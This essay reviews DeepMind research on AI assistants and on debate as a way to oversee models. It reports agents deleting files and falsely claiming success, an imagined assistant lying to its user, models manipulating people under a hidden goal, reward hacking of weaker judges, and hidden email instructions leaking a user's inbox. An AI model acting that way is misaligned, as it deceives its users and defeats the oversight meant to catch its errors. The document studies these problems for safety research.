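An adult who enjoys talking to an AI companion every evening could reasonably ask why a developer or philosopher should interfere. Others usually don't interfere when people form attachments to pets, fictional characters or unsuitable partners.

Gabriel and colleagues tried to avoid this objection by setting only minimum conditions for an appropriate relationship with an assistant. They wanted to rule out certain wrongs and leave users to decide what a good relationship would be. They drew the conditions from four values they found in human relationships: benefit, flourishing (the chance to grow and live well), autonomy and care.

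They also argued that dependence can itself reduce autonomy. Consent is valid only if a person is able to decide, has the relevant information and acts voluntarily. Someone who can't bear to lose a companion may agree to a price rise or share private information because refusing feels impossible. The relationship is also unequal, because the user can be hurt but the assistant has no feelings that make it vulnerable, and the company behind the assistant can change it at any time.

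This reply works well for limits on developers but less well for limits on users. A rule against designing an assistant to say "I missed you" so that people stay online still leaves them free to talk to it as much as they like. The limits on users are modest: *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the possibility of reminders for adults who have used an assistant for a long time, and of time limits that parents could set for children. But it also calls for developers to be especially strict about designs that encourage dependence when the users are lonely, and lonely adults may be the people who value a warm companion most.

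Measures meant to protect users can also cause the harm they aim to prevent. The Replika changes that upset users in 2023 included safety measures. The report recognised this problem and suggested that developers explain such changes and involve users in making them. It also argued that developers who create dependence take on duties beyond those of an ordinary seller. For example, a visually impaired man might decline a public support programme because his assistant already helps him get around the city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, it should take steps to reduce the harm to him.

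In the conversation with Hendrix, Shannon Vallor, who co-wrote the chapter on relationships, responded to a Replika user who had praised a companion that came without family, friends or "baggage". She said that people often learn from painful disagreements, but that a setting for choosing how much disagreement they get would not have the same value. She added that it isn't enough for individual users to be content, because communities depend on people who are willing to have difficult relationships. Her position goes further than the report's minimum conditions, so it is more open to the charge of paternalism. Gabriel said that if people want human-like agents, someone will probably build them, and he was more concerned with preventing companies from abusing users' trust.

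### When is trust warranted?

Gabriel and colleagues distinguished competence trust, the belief that an assistant does its job well, from alignment trust, the belief that it acts for the user's benefit. A traveller whose assistant always books flights and hotels without mistakes has good reason for competence trust but not yet for alignment trust, since the hotels may have paid to appear first. Users can have either kind of trust in the assistant, its developer or both, and Gabriel and colleagues wanted that trust to match the evidence. Too little trust is also a problem, because people may miss out on useful help.

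The research reviewed in the report suggests that people's trust often doesn't match the evidence. Trust in virtual agents tends to start high and fall with experience, possibly because people expect too much at first. Friendly, personal behaviour increases emotional trust and can even make up for unreliability. Most of these studies took place in controlled settings, so it was unclear whether people would respond the same way over months at home.

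Some philosophers, including Mark Ryan, argue that people can rely on an AI system to behave predictably but cannot really trust it, because trust requires someone with motives and commitments who could betray that trust. Gabriel and colleagues replied that many users experience the relationship as one of trust, and that people can trust a system indirectly by trusting those who built or tested it. They accepted part of the criticism, because it draws attention to whether the developers deserve trust.

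They also pointed out that people need less trust when they have more evidence. A developer can publish precise claims about an assistant's safety and privacy, and material that lets outsiders check them. It can also set up internal teams that test the system independently of the people who build it. But the researchers acknowledged that companies improve their reputations as soon as they sign voluntary commitments and face few consequences for breaking them. They therefore wanted regulators, auditors and civil society groups to hold developers to account, and users to have a way to seek redress.

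### Privacy

Gabriel and colleagues analysed privacy using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which means that information should flow in ways that suit the setting. This differs from the view, which people often hold, that private information is information nobody else should have. A patient's medical history may properly pass to doctors she has never met, but sending it to her coworkers would violate her privacy, even though she knows them much better.

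This suits assistants because they have to share information to do their job. An assistant that books a hotel may have to say that the guest needs a room without steps, but it usually has no reason to mention her diagnosis. It has to tell the hotel enough to get her a room she can use, without saying so much that it violates her privacy.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also separates two technical privacy problems. Input privacy concerns whether a person can get help without someone else keeping a copy of her data and using it for another purpose, such as training new models. Output privacy concerns whether someone can recover her data from what the assistant produces. For example, an attacker might send her an email with hidden instructions. If the assistant reads the email while managing her inbox, it may follow the instructions and reveal her other messages.

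Unlike rules that depend only on the user's consent, contextual integrity also protects people who never agreed to use the assistant. A user may allow it to read her whole inbox, but the friends who wrote to her gave no such permission. Its weakness is that someone has to identify the right norms and get the assistant to follow them. Norms differ between settings, and people have had little time to develop any for conversations between two assistants. In 2024 both tasks were still subjects of research.

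### When many assistants interact

Some problems appear only when many people use assistants at once. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a summary for Google DeepMind's website, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagined thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at the same moment and crashing the system, even though each was doing what its user wanted.

The report calls such cases collective action problems. Everyone would do best if all the assistants cooperated, but each can do better for its own user by not cooperating. Suppose 1,000 travellers need one room each in a town with 1,000 rooms, and every assistant reserves three refundable rooms so that its user can choose later. The 333 fastest assistants take 999 rooms, which leaves one room for the other 667 travellers. If every assistant reserved one room, every traveller would have one. But if a single assistant reserves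 one room while the others reserve three, it reduces its own user's choice and most travellers still have no room.

Gabriel told Hendrix that the same competition could arise over hospital appointments. He suggested that assistants would need shared rules, perhaps including taking turns. He also thought that assistants that exchange information might find compromises that people miss, such as ways to reduce city traffic. Vallor thought that developers could work out these rules through experience when little is at stake, but not in health care or the electricity supply, where some mistakes are impossible to correct.

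Unequal access is a related concern, because people with capable assistants might get jobs, appointments or public services ahead of people without them. Gabriel and colleagues therefore wanted assistants to be widely available and suitable for many kinds of users. Wider access would reduce this inequality, but it would also put more assistants in competition for the same rooms and appointments, so cooperation would matter more.

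These arguments rest mainly on reasoning and on comparisons with other automated systems, such as the trading programs behind flash crashes. They show how harm could arise even if every assistant serves its user well, but not how likely that harm is, which would depend on how businesses respond. In the hotel example, a simple booking fee might solve the problem.

### Which forecasts have events supported?

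The report's forecasts about accidents draw on evidence such as an experiment with DeepMind's Gopher model. Researchers gave Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the model had to ask the user for those values before answering. They then asked it for 6 + 2, a sum with no unknown values, and it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask a question every time rather than only when it lacked information. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

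The authors then described an imaginary assistant that learns to arrange its user's meetings in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, she would rather meet elsewhere. The assistant still pursues its old goal, so it lies to her about how well a vaccine works, and she falls ill. Gopher's mistake is good evidence that models can learn the wrong goal, but no evidence that they would lie to achieve it.

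Some real failures were already more serious than Gopher's. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened and insulted users, and a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. In many such cases users had tried to provoke the system, so the cases were a poor guide to how it usually behaved.

By 2026 people were reporting the kinds of accidents that the 2024 report had predicted from more autonomous systems. Unverified posts in the Reddit study, for example, described deleted files and false claims of success. These false claims are a particular problem for competence trust, because users may rely on the agent's own account to judge its work.

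The study is much less useful for checking the forecasts about society. If assistants competed for hospital appointments, a patient without an assistant would probably notice only that no appointments were left, so she would have no reason to post about AI. Researchers would need records from hospitals or booking systems to find out what had happened.

Gabriel and colleagues also discussed whether a highly capable assistant with the wrong goal could threaten human survival, and noted that scientists had reached no consensus. Critics including Richards and colleagues had argued in 2023 that concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms. Gabriel and colleagues replied that policymakers should consider both, because the same research can help with both. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly because they worried about future systems with the wrong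 goals, and developers then used it to make existing chatbots less harmful.

### What did the authors recommend?

Gabriel and colleagues wanted evaluators to test the underlying models and also study how assistants interact with users and other agents, and how they affect society. This approach builds on the three-layer framework and gives more attention to how agents affect one another. They also suggested testing human-like features in a closed environment before release and monitoring the effects of assistants afterwards.

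Several of the report's other recommendations are specific enough for an outsider to check. Assistants should always disclose that they are AI. Developers should not deliberately design them to create emotional dependence, and should have a plan for users who will suffer if a service ends. Before adding a human-like feature, developers should assess whether its benefits justify the likely harm. The advice to align assistants with principles from fair public deliberation is much harder to apply, because it depends on institutions that developers do not control.

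Following the recommendations would also require companies to act against some of their own incentives. The report says that companies may profit from keeping users dependent and from satisfying their short-term wishes. In the interview with Hendrix, Gabriel was fairly optimistic about this. He said that the next challenge was to turn ethical foresight into practice, and that an assistant that just flatters people and gives them what they want could not be the basis of a technology with a long-term future. He may be right over decades, but a company can earn a lot from a flattering product before its customers tire of it.

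Vallor said that the industry's incentives did not match the outcomes society wants. She compared AI with medicine, which took a long time to develop professional ethics that its members regard as part of the job, and suggested that regulation or public resistance might have to force a similar change in AI. Companies and governments now decide which assistants get built. She wanted people outside those institutions to have real power over these decisions, because consultation alone would give them "a voice, but not a say".

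## Have the researchers tested these ideas on models and people?

Since 2024 the group has published studies of hateful and stereotyped output, deliberate misuse, human-like behaviour and manipulation, harms that it had earlier only described. In each study, the researchers had to turn a broad concept into something they could count.

### Red teaming with structured instructions

Red-teamers tend to repeat attacks they find familiar or easy, so they can produce thousands of similar conversations and leave other weaknesses untested. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by giving each tester instructions that software had assembled from a template.

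The instructions had up to five parts: a rule in the company's content policy that the tester should get the model to break, a level of aggression for the attack, a kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. For example, a tester might pose as someone looking for entertainment and try to make the model stereotype Hispanic men. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns each.

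Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. If a tester had targeted a demographic group, the annotators usually belonged to that group.

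To see whether this matching mattered, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of the conversations. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives two figures for outsiders, 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The higher figure is more plausible, because the same table gives outsiders a rate of 41% for each of the two rules. The gap is probably about 6 percentage points rather than 15. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

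The annotators' explanations suggest that they also disagreed about what counts as harm. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while annotators outside the group more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. The people attacking the model were about as successful at provoking abuse of their own group as of others, and the difference was not significant.

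The structured instructions also helped locate failures. The model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, but comparisons by race alone or gender alone showed no significant difference.

Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR conversations with earlier red-teaming data and with conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Advice and recommendations made up about 30% of the flagged conversations, but only about 1% of those from STAR. Users may have flagged some answers for being unhelpful rather than harmful, but the comparison still shows a limit of the method, which directs testers to risks that somebody has already thought of. The study also used only English, and its instructions targeted groups only by race and gender. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the results can't show how often the model fails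 in normal use, or whether its answers hurt anyone.

### Counting reported misuse

In 2021 the taxonomy listed all four malicious uses of language models as anticipated. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, looked for real cases involving text, images, audio or video. They found 191 cases, reported between January 2023 and March 2024, by using a tool that monitors news and social media and by searching for further articles by hand. Two of the authors read each report to identify the tactics and, where possible, infer the goal.

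| Common tactics | What people did with AI | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acted as a real person, as in fake phone calls from President Biden | 55 |
| Scaling and amplification | Produced or spread large amounts of content | 34 |
| Sockpuppeting | Created false online personas | 31 |
| Falsification | Fabricated evidence, such as pictures of events that never happened | 29 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Made sexual images of real adults | 22 |
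| Appropriated likeness | Altered a real person's image | 20 |

One case could involve several tactics, so the researchers recorded 249 uses of tactics in total. In 219 of these, people exploited what the AI system was built to do. The other 30 were attacks on the systems, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. All but two of the attacks were demonstrations or tests by researchers.

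Most of the misuse took little technical skill. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27% of the recorded uses), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). In one fraud, a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate several colleagues. Other uses were troubling but did not necessarily break any company's rules. For example, two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to campaign for gun control.

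The study gave the malicious-use category a factual basis it had mostly lacked in 2021, but its figures partly reflect what the press covers. A politician's faked voice is likely to make the news, while a company may keep quiet about an attack on its computers. The researchers recorded only three uses of AI for cyberattacks and warned that covert attacks might be underrepresented. They also didn't measure the effects of misuse. They counted 66 attempts to influence opinion, but the reports rarely show whether anyone changed their mind.

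### What the 2021 taxonomy claimed about anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the clearest example of a concept in the taxonomy that researchers first listed and later measured. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues gave it a single entry, marked as anticipated, and warned that it "can lead to overreliance or unsafe use". In their invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner.

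The argument was that people assume a chatbot that sounds human has other human qualities, such as empathy and rational judgement, so they overestimate its competence and trust it too much. They then rely on it for something like psychotherapy, where its mistakes can hurt them. The main evidence was a 2012 study in which people found information more credible when it came from a more human-like chatbot. The authors acknowledged that there was little research on how people interact with powerful language models.

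### How the 2025 benchmark counts human-like behaviour

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, including Weidinger and Rieser, began by examining what chatbots write. Their benchmark, AnthroBench, covers 14 anthropomorphic behaviours from earlier research.

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
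| Claims to have inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, sensory experience |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user |

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions to prompt such behaviour, for example by asking what the chatbot most liked doing as a child. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to adapt each question to eight situations, two each from friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. In a conversation about burnout, for instance, the simulated user says that life felt easier in childhood and asks what the chatbot enjoyed at that age.

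This produced 960 openings. For each one, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and continued the conversation for five turns, with instructions to sound casual and avoid flattery. The researchers collected 4,800 replies from each of the four models they tested: Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

Software counted the first-person pronouns. For the other 13 behaviours, three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI acted as judges. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also among the four models under test. Each judge assessed every reply three times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They recorded a behaviour as present if at least two of the three judges found it.

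Suppose a chatbot tells a nervous user that deep breaths have helped it at parties. Three judges each check three times whether the reply claims a personal history. One judge marks the claim as present twice, another marks it all three times, and the last never does. The reply counts as containing the claim because two of the three judges marked it in most of their checks. The procedure takes 13 × 4,800 × 3 × 3 = 561,600 judgements for each model tested.

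All four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common category, followed by first-person pronouns. Only first-person pronouns and validation (affirming a user's feelings or opinions) appeared in more than half of each model's replies. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

The researchers also found that a test with only one question would miss much of this behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange. A human-like reply was also more likely in the turn after another one. The behaviour may reinforce itself, or the conversation may have stayed on the same subject.

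### Do people notice the behaviours that the benchmark counts?

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several parts of the method against human judgement. Crowdworkers read 290 of the conversations and rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the chatbots 3.47. These ratings don't show that real users would say the same things as the simulated user. On most behaviours, the judge models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

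The most important check was an experiment in which 1,101 adults each talked to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to show many of the behaviours to about half of them and few to the rest. The first group rated its human-likeness at 4 out of 5 on average, and the second at 3.25. The reported effect size means a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

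Participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot. Software then estimated how well human pronouns such as "she" fit the description compared with "it". For the median description, the ratio was about four to one in favour of human pronouns in the first group and three to one in the second.

This is good evidence that the behaviours, taken together, make a chatbot seem more human. But the researchers compared two deliberately extreme versions of one model, so they can't tell which behaviours caused the effect, or whether people would notice the much smaller differences between ordinary chatbots. The frequencies aren't estimates of how often the behaviours occur in everyday use, because the opening questions invited human-like answers.

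Other researchers have since used the benchmark. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) applies it to models trained to express particular values. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) keeps 13 of the behaviours but uses three different judge models, each answering only once. Changing the judges can alter the counts, so scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the definitions are the same.

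### Does a more human-like chatbot win more trust?

AnthroBench does not measure overreliance, the harm named in the 2021 entry. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues at Google Research tested an earlier step in the argument, that human-likeness leads to trust, in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). Mark Diaz had also co-written STAR.

In their main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was, and also its design, including whether it had a human name, an informal style and an uneven response speed. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the version with both sets of human-like features scored 0.39 points higher than the version with neither.

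Participants then played a game with a financial incentive, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least human-like versions received almost the same amount. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not differ significantly either, but participants wrote more to the more human-like version.

People saw the chatbot as more human but did not conclude that it was more competent. The 2021 argument needs that conclusion to explain why people would trust the chatbot too much, so the results count against that part of it. However, the conversations lasted only about four minutes and concerned harmless topics. Someone who asks about chest pain may respond differently to a warm and confident reply. The researchers also barred the chatbot from claiming to have a body or emotions, so they did not test several of the behaviours in AnthroBench.

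The average also hid differences between countries. Human-like design increased self-reported trust in Brazil, while one human-like version reduced it in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treated these results as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

The researchers had earlier asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human or machine-like. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22.5% mentioned response speed, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. AnthroBench has a separate measure for claims of sentience but none for flow or speed, so it may leave out features that matter more to users than some it includes.

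### What was lost between the concept and the number?

The 2021 entry was about people who rely on a chatbot and get hurt. AnthroBench counts humanlike behaviours in a chatbot's replies, its human check measures people's impressions of the chatbot, and the trust game measures how many points people hand over. None of these tests measures whether anyone acts on bad advice. Researchers can now measure the early steps of the argument quite precisely, but they know much less about the harm that made it a safety concern.

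The measurements also don't cover a second concern from the 2021 entry, that people might blame a human-like chatbot for its mistakes and overlook the company that built it. They don't establish which behaviours are acceptable either, a question the 2024 report on assistants discussed at length. Ibrahim and colleagues accepted that first-person pronouns are fairly harmless, while expressions of attachment may encourage dependence. They therefore reported the frequency of each behaviour separately, which is more useful than a total that treats them all as equally serious.

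Developers now have a test they can repeat, which the 2021 description did not give them. A company can use it to check whether a new version of its chatbot claims to have childhood memories more often than the old one, and whether it does so mainly with users who want a friend.

### From a definition of manipulation to an experiment

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured effects on people more directly. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

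As the 2024 report did, Akbulut and colleagues contrasted manipulation with rational persuasion. They held that an attempt to manipulate can be wrong even if it fails, so they measured attempts and results separately. For attempts, they had a judge model look for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. For results, they measured changes in belief and willingness to act.

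In the policy experiments, participants first rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. Some then read cards that favoured one side, while others discussed the proposal with the model for at least five turns. One version of the model had a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another had the same goal but instructions not to deceive them or make up information. Afterwards participants rated the proposal again and could sign a petition or donate part of a small bonus. The petitions and donations were not real, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

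The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Yet the two sets of instructions often led to similar effects on people. On policy and finance, the model generally changed beliefs more than the cards did under either set. The effects were weaker on health, where the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing belief.

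The results also varied by cue. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of tests, so they are weak evidence about any single cue. There is stronger evidence for the overall result that a developer can't judge how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative phrases. This supports the view in the 2023 framework that results from the capability layer are only a proxy for harm.

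It is less clear how much of the persuasion was manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the findings, presented them as evidence about AI's ability to change thought and behaviour in negative and deceptive ways. But participants may have changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons, or because a conversation held their attention better than a set of cards. Akbulut and colleagues called the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate these possibilities. Testing a third version of the model that argued openly and honestly would have helped to separate them.

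The study also gives two reasons for caution about AnthroBench. Conversations with simulated participants contained more manipulative cues than those with real people, probably because simulated participants behave differently. AnthroBench's frequencies also come from conversations with simulated users, so they could be biased in a similar way. In addition, results from India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and AnthroBench has been validated only with English speakers.

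### Which layer still lacks studies?

The group has made the most progress at the human interaction layer, for which few evaluations existed when the group proposed the framework in 2023. The experiments on human-likeness, trust and manipulation, including those at Google Research, involved nearly 15,000 people. But each participant took part in only one session, whereas the 2024 report's concerns about attachment and dependence involve changes over months or years.

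Researchers elsewhere have begun to follow users for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 people who used Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, with 439 responses to a follow-up about a year later. Continued companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The survey can't prove that the chatbots caused the lower well-being, since people who were already withdrawing from friends may have been more likely to keep using them. The large drop in responses could also have distorted the result. Still, a year-long study can detect a gradual loss of human contact that wouldn't be visible in a single conversation.

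The systemic impact layer still lacks studies of this kind. The misuse study comes closest because it collected events from across society, but it counted tactics rather than effects. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledged that experiments with individuals only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies. None of the studies measures effects on employment, inequality or the environment, all of which the 2021 taxonomy included.

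To study manipulation at this scale, researchers could compare public opinion in places with heavy and light use of a chatbot, and check whether opinion shifts after the company changes the chatbot's behaviour. The DeepMind group could try this on Google's own products more easily than outsiders could, if Google lets it use the records.

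## How does this work differ from experiments on human oversight?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, called for experiments on whether people can judge arguments between AI systems. Irving later moved to DeepMind and co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy of harms. Both publications hold that researchers must study people as well as machines, but the essay treats people as judges whose mistakes could spoil an AI system's training, while the taxonomy treats them as those the system might hurt.

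### Why ask people to stand in for machines?

Developers often train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Irving and Askell expected this to become harder as models improved, because a capable model can make mistakes that people don't notice. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model will learn to produce answers that sound right if people reward them.

Debate is one possible remedy. Two models argue for different answers, and training rewards the one that the judge picks as the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, two models help someone choose a holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but she can judge the argument about it. The hope is that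 the best way to win is to give true and useful answers, because an opponent can expose a false one.

A judge who drops a prejudice when a debater points it out will reward honest arguments, but one who enjoys having the prejudice confirmed will train the models to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people were on.

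Models in 2019 could not hold such debates in ordinary language, so the essay proposed that people play both debaters as well as the judge. This substitution makes sense because the uncertainty was about how the judge would respond to good and bad arguments, and people can write those arguments. It also let social scientists start work without any machine learning. But human debaters can distort the result. A person who is lying may hesitate, and an expert may have no practice at defending a falsehood, so the honest side could win for reasons that would not apply to a machine.

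The experiments also need questions to which the researchers know the right answer, the wrong answer is plausible, and the debaters know more than the judge. In one informal trial, two debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions.

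They also wanted to know whether researchers could identify good judges, train people to judge better, or get more reliable verdicts from teams.

### An experiment with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to the one the essay had proposed. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. The questions were about long science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

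The researchers ranked judges by a score that rewarded accuracy, honest confidence and speed:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice would score about −0.42 after assigning 80% to the right answer and about −2.42 after assigning it 20%, so a confident mistake lowers the score far more than an extra round does.

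The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

The errors had different causes. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled expert could presumably do more often. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. This is a reason to expect debate to work better than consultancy as models improve. However, the researchers found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 argued in place of people, possibly because it was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

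A year later, debates between models did help human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used similar stories and mainly GPT-4 Turbo as the expert. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. These results describe practised judges rather than the public, because the researchers trained 30 recruits and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

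Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. With model judges, this made verdicts more accurate in debate, where each expert had an opponent, and less accurate in consultancy, where the expert had none.

### An experiment with weaker models as judges

Zac Kenton, another co-author of the taxonomy, led a study at Google DeepMind that replaced the human judges with models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

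In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. This imitates the real problem better, because a future system may differ from its supervisors in reasoning ability as well as in what it has read.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. But the researchers acknowledged that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline to beat. When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest, though letting them read it worked better still. On the text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest and strongest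 judges did better alone.

The researchers then tested the model arguing for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary use. A judge who heard only that model was about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. When an opponent also argued, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. In training, it may be worth rejecting some extra right answers to catch more wrong ones, because approving a model's errors teaches it to repeat them.

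The study could not show how people would judge such debates, or what would happen if developers trained models to win them.

### The results from 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has since tested oversight during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions and the judge read the criticism, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

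The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

In early trials with no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers had to set a limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. Without one, the critic learned what persuaded the judge instead of what was true. This is the danger the 2019 essay described, with a model as the biased judge.

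The most recent evidence from human participants is weaker than the figures from 2023 and 2024 suggest. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

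Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but random guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The two groups also started from different levels and finished only about nine percentage points apart. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

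Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. That fits the idea of a threshold, but Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable judge than Gemma, also did somewhat worse after debate, though the decline was not statistically significant.

Presentation can also mislead human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had first tested the devices on models and kept only those that swayed at least one, so the result shows that judges are vulnerable but doesn't measure how much an average debate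 misleads them.

It is also unclear how long any oversight method will keep working. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Comparing the two kinds of work

| | Oversight experiments | DeepMind's sociotechnical work |
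|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a judge who knows less reach the right verdict? | Whom might a system harm, how, and under what conditions? |
| Role of the person | A judge, whose verdict may train the model | A user, worker, bystander or citizen who may suffer harm |
| What researchers measure | Accuracy and confidence of verdicts, and sometimes the effect on training | Outputs, beliefs, behaviour and effects on society |
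| What counts as failure | The judge accepts a false answer or rejects a true one | Someone is worse off, whether or not the answer was true |
| Time horizon | Short sessions, as preparation for systems that people can't check | Present and foreseeable systems, with effects that may take years |
| Output | A procedure with a measured success rate | Lists of risks, evaluation methods and recommendations, with some experiments since 2024 |

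The main difference is that oversight experiments count a judge's wrong answer as a failure, while DeepMind's sociotechnical work counts harm to people. If a chatbot gives a stranger a woman's real phone number, a judge who marks the answer as correct is right, but the woman has still lost her privacy. A judge who chooses the wrong answer about a science-fiction story has failed at the task without harming anyone.

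The people are also in different situations. A judge in these experiments knows that one of two answers is false and has agreed to spend time finding out which. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually gets one answer, with no warning that it may be false and no opponent to criticise it. She may also be frightened or in a hurry.

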